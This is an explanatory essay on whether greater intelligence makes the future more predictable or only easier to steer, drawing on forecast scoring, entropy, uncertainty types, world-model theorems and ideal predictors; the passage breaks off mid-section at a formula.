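# Does greater intelligence make the future more predictable, or only easier to change?

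## The question and the terms it needs

People expect an intelligent agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, to predict and to plan. A predictor says what will happen, while a planner chooses actions to bring about what it wants. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers disagree about how these two abilities change as an agent becomes more intelligent. The agent might predict the future more and more precisely, or it might face much the same uncertainty as everyone else but have more ways to respond to events and shape them.

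In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could calculate the future from them. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Nobody expects such an intellect to exist, but one can still make the weaker claim that the more an agent knows and the better it reasons, the fewer futures it has to take seriously.

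Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, quote Laplace to argue against this inference. They consider a mind with any amount of computing power and memory, bound only by physical law, and ask which tasks it would still do little better than people. People already do some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, almost perfectly. Other tasks are so hard that no mind could do them very well, and Heninger and Johnson put some kinds of prediction in this group. They add that intelligence is much less useful where it cannot produce better predictions to plan with.

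That last step is questionable if intelligence works mainly through steering, which means choosing actions that make a preferred outcome more likely. An agent can prepare for several outcomes at once, change course as it learns more, or push events where it wants them. It may then get the result it wanted without having foreseen much of what happened along the way. The two views are partly compatible, since an agent cannot steer if it has no idea what its actions will lead to.

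### Three uncertainties about one storm

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "uncertainty about the future" covers three things:

- an agent's uncertainty about what will happen if it does nothing;
- its uncertainty about what will happen if it carries out its own plan;
- other people's uncertainty about a world that has the agent in it.

A sailor anchored off a small island with a hurricane three days away can get a much better forecast now than in 1990. The average error in a three-day forecast of an Atlantic storm's position was about 300 nautical miles then and is about 100 today, according to *Mariner's Tropical Cyclone Guide* (Flynn, 2023), a handbook from the US National Hurricane Center. The error still grows quickly the further ahead the forecast looks. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it averaged 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days, according to *Forecast Verification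 Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

The rest of the story is invented. In the morning, the forecast gives a 10% chance that gales will reach the anchorage, and the sailor plans to stay. By evening the storm has turned, and the chance is 50%. She now has better information but is less sure what will happen if she stays. She decides to run for shelter, which lowers her chance of meeting gales to 2%. The outcome of her plan is now more predictable, although the storm itself is no easier to predict than before she decided.

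In the morning, her family ashore knew where she would be on Thursday. Now she could be in any of four harbours, and they have no reason to think one more likely than another. If her engine had been broken, they could have said exactly where she would be. Her ability to act has made it harder for them to predict where she will be, but easier to predict whether she will be safe. Whether their uncertainty has grown or shrunk therefore depends on what they are trying to predict.

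Sailors relied on this kind of manoeuvre when forecasts were much worse. *What is the Mariner's 1-2-3 rule?*, an older page of guidance for ships, describes a danger area around the storm's forecast track: 100 nautical miles at one day, 200 at two and 300 at three, widened by the expected reach of the gales. Those distances were the forecasters' long-run average errors, rounded. A captain who kept outside the area needed to know only how wrong the forecast was likely to be, not where the storm would go. Flynn writes that the Hurricane Center no longer endorses the rule because forecasts have improved. When the likely error is smaller, a ship can take a shorter detour and be just as safe.

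### Measuring uncertainty

Forecast uncertainty, in the sense used from here on, is how widely an agent's probabilities are spread over the possible outcomes, given what it knows. The usual measure of that spread is entropy, which comes from the founding paper of information theory. Shannon (1948), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked for a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, that grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and that gives the same total when one breaks a choice into two successive choices. Apart from the choice of unit, only one formula does all of this:

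H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and with logarithms to base 2 the answer comes in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero and a fair coin toss has one bit. Four equally likely outcomes have two. For the sailor, the figures are these:

| Uncertainty | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, about gales at the anchorage if she stays | 10% chance: 0.47 bits | 50% chance: 1 bit |
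| Hers, about meeting gales under her plan | plan is to stay: 0.47 bits | plan is to leave, 2% chance: 0.14 bits |
| Her family's, about where she will be on Thursday | one place: 0 bits | four harbours: 2 bits |

In the top row, she learned something and her entropy went up. This is consistent with Shannon's proof that knowing one thing never increases uncertainty about another, because the result holds on average, over everything one might have learned. Suppose the morning's 10% meant there was a one-in-five chance that the evening forecast would be 50% and a four-in-five chance that it would be an all-clear. Her expected entropy by evening was then 0.2 bits, well below the morning's 0.47. Her entropy rose because she got the 50% forecast.

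### Scoring forecasts

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is but not how accurate its beliefs are, so a person who is certain and wrong has an entropy of zero. Comparing beliefs with the facts requires a score. The most common one comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their scores under the existing schemes by reporting something other than what they believed, and he wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to do so.

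The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.) To see why honesty pays, suppose rain follows with probability p and the forecaster announces q. The expected score is

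p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Moving the forecast away from that point in either direction makes the expected score worse.

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every day. The squared gap is 0.7², or 0.49, on rainy days and 0.3², or 0.09, on dry days, so the average over all days is 0.21. A second forecaster says 10% on three quarters of days and 90% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. These forecasts also average 30%, but their score is 0.09.

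Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often it rains. It rains on 30% of the days given 30%, and likewise for the days given 10% and 90%. The colleague's forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Anyone can therefore make sharp forecasts by stating extreme probabilities. The paper recommends choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

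Good calibration alone is weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who had complete knowledge of the current state of the weather, with one who always gave the long-run distribution and two whose forecasts were deliberately distorted. All four passed the standard calibration check. It measures only where outcomes fall within the forecast ranges, pooled over all occasions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

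Ranking forecasters becomes simple under a stricter requirement, that events given a particular probability happen at that rate. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that among forecasts calibrated in this sense, a forecast has the lowest loss exactly when it is the sharpest. In the rain example, the (q − p)² term is zero for a calibrated forecaster, so the score is the average of p(1 − p), which is small only when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

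Without calibration the link breaks. Two more forecasters in the same town make the point, one of whom rounds the colleague's 10% and 90% to 0% and 100%:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average entropy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| Says 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| Says 0% or 100% on the same days | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| Always says 0% | 0.30 | 0 bits |

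The forecaster who rounds makes narrower forecasts than the colleague but scores slightly worse. The forecaster who rules out rain every day makes equally narrow forecasts and scores worse than the one who always says 30%.

Real forecasters make this mistake. Brier reported a series of 85 rain forecasts sorted into five bands. Rain followed no more than half the time in any band, even when the forecast had been between 80% and 100%. Brier thought the forecasts carried information but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. A successor who did this would say 50% on days when the first forecaster said 90%. The successor would be the better forecaster but would report more uncertainty, about one bit instead of half a bit. So a fall in an agent's stated uncertainty is evidence of knowledge only if its calibration has not worsened. More intelligence could raise or lower that uncertainty, depending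 on how overconfident the agent was to begin with.

### Ignorance and chance

How much a better forecaster could improve predictions depends on how much of the remaining uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatory. More data, a better model or more thought could remove epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty would remain for any predictor, even with all the evidence anyone could get. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, the same as for the coin, but a dictionary would show that the word means head, and nothing comparable exists for the coin.

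Both questions have an entropy of one bit, so entropy does not distinguish them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a closer pair, a coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias. The right forecast for the next toss is 50% in both cases. From a hundred practice tosses, the forecaster would learn a good deal about the second coin but nothing useful about the first.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on who is modelling it. Engineers who assess the safety of structures use the same two terms, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a new measurement can change the classification. When two groups overlap on one measured feature, some cases look like pure chance, but the groups may separate cleanly once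 the learner records another feature. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), however, the randomness of radioactive decay follows from physical law, and no richer model would make it deterministic.

An agent's uncertainty also depends on which evidence it can reach. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with a hidden fair bit and two places to look. Observations at the first place are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while a single observation at the second reveals it. An agent that can look only at the first place stays one bit uncertain even after a billion observations. Although the agent is merely ignorant, neither more of its usual data nor more thought will help, and it has to act by looking somewhere else.

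In Laplace's picture, all uncertainty is epistemic, and a good enough mind with good enough data could remove it. The case for steering is stronger if much uncertainty is aleatory, but it doesn't depend on that. The sailor's detour works equally well whether the storm's path is random or the forecasters know too little to predict it.

The limits of prediction matter to several fields. Weather scientists want to know whether better models and instruments can add more days of useful forecast or whether the atmosphere makes that impossible. Economists disagree about whether any forecaster can be reliably more accurate than market prices, which affects how much investors and governments should trust forecasts. Philosophers of social science dispute whether human affairs allow the kind of prediction astronomers achieve, since people can hear a forecast and react to it. The question has become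 more pressing for writers on how far machines could surpass human abilities, as machines have become good forecasters. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for predicting world events, for the first time, and noted that nobody knows how far the best forecasters, human or machine, still are from the limit of what anyone could know. Heninger and Johnson care about that limit because a superintelligence will find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person if even it cannot predict how that person will respond to what it says.

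## Whether prediction and planning are part of what intelligence is

Some writers think we can know, before measuring a single forecast, that a more intelligent agent will be less uncertain about the future. In their view, prediction is part of what intelligence is. Philosophers call a claim of this kind constitutive, and the argument behind it has four steps:

1. Intelligence is success at reaching goals in many different situations.
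2. Such success requires expectations about what each action would lead to.
3. A more intelligent agent therefore has more accurate expectations, so it predicts better.
4. An agent that predicts better is less uncertain about what will happen.

Most of the technical work is about whether success requires expectations about the future. The case that it does is fairly strong, although thermostats and other simple devices are exceptions. But this doesn't show that greater intelligence makes the future more predictable, because a better predictor can still be very uncertain.

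### Definitions of intelligence

The idea goes back at least to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think with a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads, somewhat as an engineer tests a model of a bridge before building the bridge. Someone with such a model can try out actions in thought, choose the best and prepare for future events. AI researchers now speak of a world model, meaning an agent's internal representation of how events lead to other events, including the effects of its own actions. They use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things called world models, and adds that a world model need not capture everything about its environment.

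Craik was describing human thought. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit any agent at all. They went through the definitions that psychologists had given and concluded that intelligence measures the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any set of rules that a computer program could describe, including rules that involve chance. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. The agent's intelligence,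 Υ, is the weighted sum of V over all environments. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter note that intelligence tests reward its use. People continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the weights, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. If they are right, the formula may rank some agents wrongly, but their objection doesn't affect the definition in words.

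The formula counts only reward, but prediction still matters because agents that cannot predict miss rewards. Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents, one of which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the best record. They put it at the bottom of a playground slide, where it can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large as the one for resting. The agent looks only one reward ahead, so it stays at the bottom except when it climbs by accident. Another agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it chooses to climb.

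Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from luck. In one example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player says yes every time, but does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew. Their formula has no term for prediction, but they judge a choice by what the agent had reason to expect.

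Others include prediction in the definition of intelligence. The computer scientist Curry Guinn argues in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) that the main function of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it. On this account, one agent is more intelligent than another if it is better at predicting what will happen, anticipating how its own actions could change that, and choosing actions likely to serve its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. They defend this division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As they summarise the theorem, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had probabilities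 for what will happen and a numerical value for each outcome.

The words "as if" weaken this support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, discuss a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's beliefs from its choices. They note that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts purely at random. An observer who does so learns nothing about what the agent knows of the world. To show that success requires expectations, one needs a theorem that ties an agent's success to facts about its environment.

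### Control without forecasts

A thermostat keeps a room warm by switching the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This is the simplest case of feedback control, and a reflex works in much the same way. Both clearly seem to succeed without predicting anything, but a well-known theorem is often taken to prove that even a thermostat must have a model.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose actions combine with the state of a system to produce an outcome. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Suppose that with the heater on, a room reaches 20 degrees in cold weather and 30 in mild weather, and with it off, the room reaches 10 degrees in cold weather and 20 in mild weather. A regulator that tossed a coin each day to decide whether to heat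 would produce all three temperatures. One that heats only in cold weather always produces 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

The proof generalises this. If a regulator takes different actions in the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring one of the actions. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that have different results. Mixing actions that have the same result has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator is a fixed table with one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this table a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

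That is a very weak sense of "model". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that it takes some imagination to get from the theorem to its usual interpretation. As Richens and colleagues point out, the table can list the same action for every state. If closing a shutter kept the room at 20 degrees in any weather, a device that closed it every day would count as a model of the weather. The table also contains nothing about what happens next, since the regulator responds to the system's current state. Success means only that outcomes are constant, so a heating system that reliably let the pipes freeze would count as successful.

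*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the sense used by Conant and Ashby's theorem. The thermostat therefore fits the theorem, but because it makes no forecasts, it also shows that the theorem cannot support the claim that success needs them. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from the many artificial-life systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent can regulate something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. This result covers more cases than Conant and Ashby's, but it concerns how an observer may describe the agent.

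Conant and Ashby saw an advantage in anticipation. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When experimenters blow icy air past the animal, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that waits for errors can never remove all variation, while one that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle remove it entirely. So a reflex can control without forecasting, though an agent that detects trouble early will often do better.

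### Agents that must encode a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought an intelligent agent could keep looking at the world and reacting to it, without needing to represent it. Richens and colleagues asked whether this could work for an agent with many goals. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and can reach any state from any other. It always sees which state it is in, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The only assumption about how the agent works inside is that it acts without randomness.

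Such an agent's choices reveal what it knows. Imagine a robot in a building where pressing a certain button takes it to the roof 30% of the time. Someone gives it a goal it can reach in two ways. It can turn left first and then get to the roof on at most 40 of its next 100 presses, or turn right first and get there on more than 40. A competent robot turns left, because 40 or fewer is much more likely. If the threshold is 20 instead of 40, it turns right. It switches at about 30, so an observer who tries different thresholds can work out that the probability is about 30% without looking inside the robot.

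Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can do this for every action in every state. If the true probability is P, the error in the reconstructed one is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that achieves 90% of the best success rate on goals of depth 101 must encode the probability of a 30% event to within about 7 percentage points. At depth 10,001, the margin is 0.7 points. Even a poor performer must be accurate if its goals are long enough. An agent with only a tenth of the best success rate must still be within 7 points on goals of depth 901. For a 1% event, however, the first agent's margin at depth 101 is 1.5 points, so it can treat the event as impossible and stay within the margin.

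Real agents tend to be good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the assumption. The paper tests this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the trained agent failed completely at some goals. The model extracted from its behaviour was still accurate on average, and it improved with depth at about the rate in the formula.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, provided each goal must be achieved by its next action. The probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour, so it need not have learned them. A thermostat is similar because it has one goal and acts only on the present reading. Brooks's view may therefore be right for insects and simple robots, but it fails for an agent that can handle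 many long-term goals.

The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is about an agent that keeps the same goal while the world changes, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, and has to work out how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which chooses well after each of a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which records what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. If the agent's expected result is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ. The set of changes has to cover every variable in the environment, which is a demanding requirement. The theorem also applies only to tasks such as diagnosis,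 in which the agent's decision does not affect the relevant part of the world. They expect that they could drop this restriction, which mainly simplifies the proofs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the later theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the whole state of the world. An agent that randomises still needs a model if it achieves more than half the best success rate. Even an agent that sees nothing can satisfy the theorem if it knows the odds, picks the better bet with its first action and then wanders at random until it reaches the goal, possibly without knowing that it has. This works because the theorem sets no time limit, and Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if delay were penalised. It does not hold if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the actual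 state of the world.

Cifuentes also gives an example of success without knowledge. Two places look identical, and an agent must act differently in each to reach a third. An agent with no memory that always responds to the same sight in the same way never arrives, but one that acts at random eventually does, although it never knows where it is.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to rebuild a model, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. This limit, which they state themselves, is the most important one for the constitutive argument. A gigantic list of correct responses would satisfy the theorem as well as Craik's small-scale model would. An agent that tried out actions in thought would need far less storage, which is a good practical reason to expect capable agents to work this way, but no theorem here requires it.

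### What a model can leave out

Knowing the probabilities that matter to one's goals is much less than knowing the future. Legg and Hutter describe an environment so complex that the agent can predict almost nothing it will see, but which gives the agent the highest possible reward whatever it does. They conclude that a false picture of the world can be the best one for an agent's purposes, as long as the errors are about things that don't affect its reward. The sailor in the earlier example can be wrong about everything on land and still find shelter.

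The world-model theorems are consistent with this. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover includes only the variables that influence the agent's results. Richens and colleagues recover every transition probability, but only because the agent has to be good at goals that test each of them. The more kinds of goals an agent takes on, the more it needs to know about the world, and the more plausible it is that intelligence requires prediction. The claim is also more plausible under Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments.

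Still, the more successful of two agents doesn't necessarily predict better. The theorems show that an agent must have a minimum of knowledge about the world to succeed at many long goals. But even an accurate model doesn't guarantee success, and Richens and colleagues mention agents that have learned one and fail because they plan badly. Such an agent might predict better than a much more successful rival.

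### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

If intelligence means predicting and steering, then intelligent agents predict and steer by definition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Reason, objects to including steering. The reviewer argues that their definition makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent that shapes the world, which turns a claim that needs evidence into a tautology. The reviewer's counterexamples are an economist who understands markets without directing them and Google Maps, which predicts commute times but cannot clear the traffic.

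Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer, which is that good prediction requires some steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to design an experiment, and may find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. The reviewer replies that this shows only that systems that cannot act will be unable to make some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

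Both points seem right. The ability to act can improve an agent's predictions, as in Young's example of the hidden bit, where the agent had to look in the right place. But for this the agent only needs to choose what to observe and think about, which doesn't imply that it will try to change anything else. The reviewer's objection applies most strongly to readers who treat the definition as evidence of what machines will do. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers who prefer another definition to use it, since "words are just words", so their warning about AI has to rest on separate arguments about how particular systems behave.

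The two-part definition also implies that an agent can become more intelligent by getting better at only one of the two parts. Suppose two sailors have the same hurricane forecast, and one of them thinks of a sheltered inlet that the other has overlooked. She is no better at predicting the storm, but most people would say that thinking of the inlet took intelligence.

### How uncertain a good predictor can be

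Suppose, though, that the more intelligent agent does predict better. Yudkowsky and Soares write that better predictors "concentrate more and more of their anticipations on the truth, almost by definition". They score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and by that score a better predictor does put more probability on the truth on average. This leaves open whether the predictor ends up nearly certain or hardly less uncertain than before.

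Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game is a case where the change is tiny. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. Take a newcomer who thinks that 0, 1 and 2 heads are equally likely and guesses at random, and an expert who knows the true odds and always guesses 1:

| | Newcomer | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chances given to 0, 1 and 2 heads | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
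| Entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.50 bits |
| Average probability given to what happens | 33% | 37.5% |
| Games won | 33% | 50% |

With fair coins, nobody guessing before the coins settle can do better than the expert. The expert has a perfect model of the game and wins 50% more games than the newcomer, but is almost as uncertain about each toss. A small improvement in prediction produces a large improvement in results here because it is enough to identify the best guess.

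The world-model theorems support the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues extract transition probabilities from a competent agent, which supports the claim that capable agents know the odds of each outcome. Knowing the odds can still leave the outcome uncertain. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a perfect agent encodes 50% for each and remains one bit uncertain.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar in a note on the stock market, their example of a superhuman predictor. Hardly anyone can predict short-term share prices better than the market does. But they write that today's price is only the least bad guess about tomorrow's, and that one should remain uncertain whether the price will go up or down.

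Guinn accepts that intelligence is for prediction and planning, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the constitutive argument. Future events fall within certain ranges, and Guinn thinks that even much more knowledge may not narrow them. Guinn supports this with a calculation about chaos and an experiment with a chess program, and infers that machines with vastly more computing power may be only slightly more intelligent than people, because they will be only slightly better at predicting and planning. This inference depends on measuring intelligence by those two abilities. If intelligence is measured by results, as Legg and Hutter do, the gap could be much larger than the difference in foresight, as it is between the two players in the coin game.

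Dominitz and Manski see intelligence mainly as drawing up a realistic list of possibilities. The list can be too short, if someone rules things out without good reason, or too long, if someone ignores credible information. Suppose that 70% of the people in a poll answer, and 60% of those support a proposal. An analyst who assumes that the rest support it at the same rate reports 60% support. One who assumes nothing about them knows only that support among everyone sampled is between 42% and 72%. Polling ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share refused to answer. When there is no evidence about the people who refused, the second analyst is more intelligent by Dominitz and Manski's standard, and also more uncertain. If good evidence about them turned up, an intelligent analyst would use it to narrow the range.

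## What better reasoning can remove from uncertainty and what it leaves

The careful poll analyst could have narrowed the range of support only by learning about the people who refused to answer, not by thinking harder. In other cases an agent already has the information it needs but uses it poorly. A more intelligent agent may therefore predict better because it has more evidence, has a better model of how the evidence bears on the outcome, or does more computation and so works out more of what its evidence and model imply.

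### What evidence is worth

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain condition, and that a test for it is right 90% of the time, both for patients who have the condition and for those who don't. For every 100 patients, the results on average are these:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 9 | 1 |
| Patients without it | 9 | 81 |
| Chance that a patient with this result has it | 50% | 1.2% |
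| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.10 bits |

Before the test, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A positive result raises it to 1 bit, much as the evening forecast did for the sailor. But 82 of the 100 patients get a negative result, and the average entropy after the test is about 0.26 bits. The test therefore removes 0.21 bits on average, though it leaves the 18 patients who test positive less sure than they were.

Those 18 are still better off for having a doctor who knows the result. Suppose the condition causes ten weeks of illness if untreated. Treatment prevents the illness but causes two weeks of side effects, whether or not the patient had the condition. Without the test, the best policy is to treat nobody, and the 100 patients lose 100 weeks in total. With the test, they lose 46 weeks: 36 from treating the 18 who test positive, and ten from the illness of the one patient whom the test missed. A patient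 with a positive result is as uncertain as possible about having the condition, but knows that treatment will mean exactly two weeks of side effects.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Whatever an agent learns, it can still do what it would have done without looking. Given any particular result, then, its best action is at least as good, by its new probabilities, as the action it had in mind before. This remains true when one averages over the possible results:

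Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

Here e is a result, a is an action, and U is expected utility, a number for how much the agent values what it expects to follow. On the left, the agent picks the best action after seeing the result, while on the right it picks one action in advance. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the result, so a test that could never change the treatment is worth nothing, however much it lowers the entropy.

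Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence uses no resources and does not change the situation, and that the agent updates its probabilities correctly. It is also about expected outcomes, so some people may still end up worse off. In the example, nine healthy patients spend two weeks on a treatment they would have avoided if nobody had tested them.

The theorem is about a lone decision maker, and it can fail when other people respond to the information. Two farmers on a flood plain might agree to share the loss if either barn floods. If they both learn first which barn will flood, the farmer whose barn is safe has no reason to agree. So before the news comes, each farmer could reasonably prefer that nobody find out.

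### What models and computation add

A patient who tests positive might reason that the test is right 90% of the time, so the chance of having the condition must be 90%. This common mistake comes from a model that leaves out how rare the condition is. The mistaken forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an expected Brier score of 0.41. The correct forecast of 50% is again more uncertain, with an entropy of 1 bit, but it has a better expected score of 0.25.

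In the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², p is the probability that the evidence supports and q is the agent's forecast. A better model or more computation can bring q closer to p, which reduces (q − p)² to zero at best, but only new evidence can change p(1 − p).

Computation can still remove a great deal of uncertainty. An astronomer who has measured the positions and speeds of the sun, the moon and the earth has the information to say whether there will be an eclipse on a given day next century, but may have no idea until someone does the calculation. (In chaotic systems, small measurement errors would soon ruin such a forecast.) Entropy in its usual form does not count uncertainty that calculation alone could remove, because it is defined for an agent that sees every consequence of what it knows. But no calculation on a piece of evidence can extract more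 information about an outcome than the evidence contains, a result in information theory known as the data-processing inequality. Thinking about the positive test for a year would therefore still leave the probability at 50%.

Experiments on AI forecasters can vary these ingredients separately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a small language model about events in the news, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They gave it relevant articles published at least a month before the answer was due, and this extra evidence greatly improved its forecasts. They also trained it on about 52,000 questions they had generated from older news. This training gave it a better model of the world, and it then matched much larger commercial systems in accuracy and calibration.

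### The ideal predictor

An imaginary predictor with no limit on computation could help show what reasoning alone can achieve. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one for sequences of 0s and 1s. It covers every process that a computer program could describe and starts by giving simpler processes more weight, using the same weights that Legg and Hutter later used in their measure of intelligence. As the sequence unfolds, the predictor shifts weight to the processes that have predicted it well.

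Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of this predictor is finite. If q is its probability that the next symbol is 1, and p is the true probability, then

Σ E[(q − p)²] ≤ K × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 K

The sum covers every prediction the predictor will ever make, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that generates the sequence. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. The expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than 10 percentage points is therefore at most about 35,000, even in a sequence that never ends.

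The bound covers only the gap between q and p. If the process is a fair coin, the predictor soon gives heads a probability close to 50%, but it remains about one bit uncertain about every toss. Perfect reasoning finds the right probabilities but doesn't remove the randomness they describe. Nobody can build this predictor, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly.

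In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence it always gets wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor and always outputting the opposite of the symbol it predicts. The sequence is completely determined, and the program is hardly longer than the predictor itself. Legg also proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex, so no short program can learn to predict everything.

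The uncertainty in Legg's sequences is only epistemic, because a more complex predictor could learn any one of them. Such sequences may also be rare, because each is built using a copy of the predictor's program. The weather is not produced this way, although a human opponent who has studied the forecaster might try to anticipate its predictions and act against them.

### Irreducible error

For real forecasting problems, nobody knows the true probabilities, and researchers have to estimate how much error is unavoidable. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give an exact definition. Let X be everything recorded about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction. The average squared error then has two parts:

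E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

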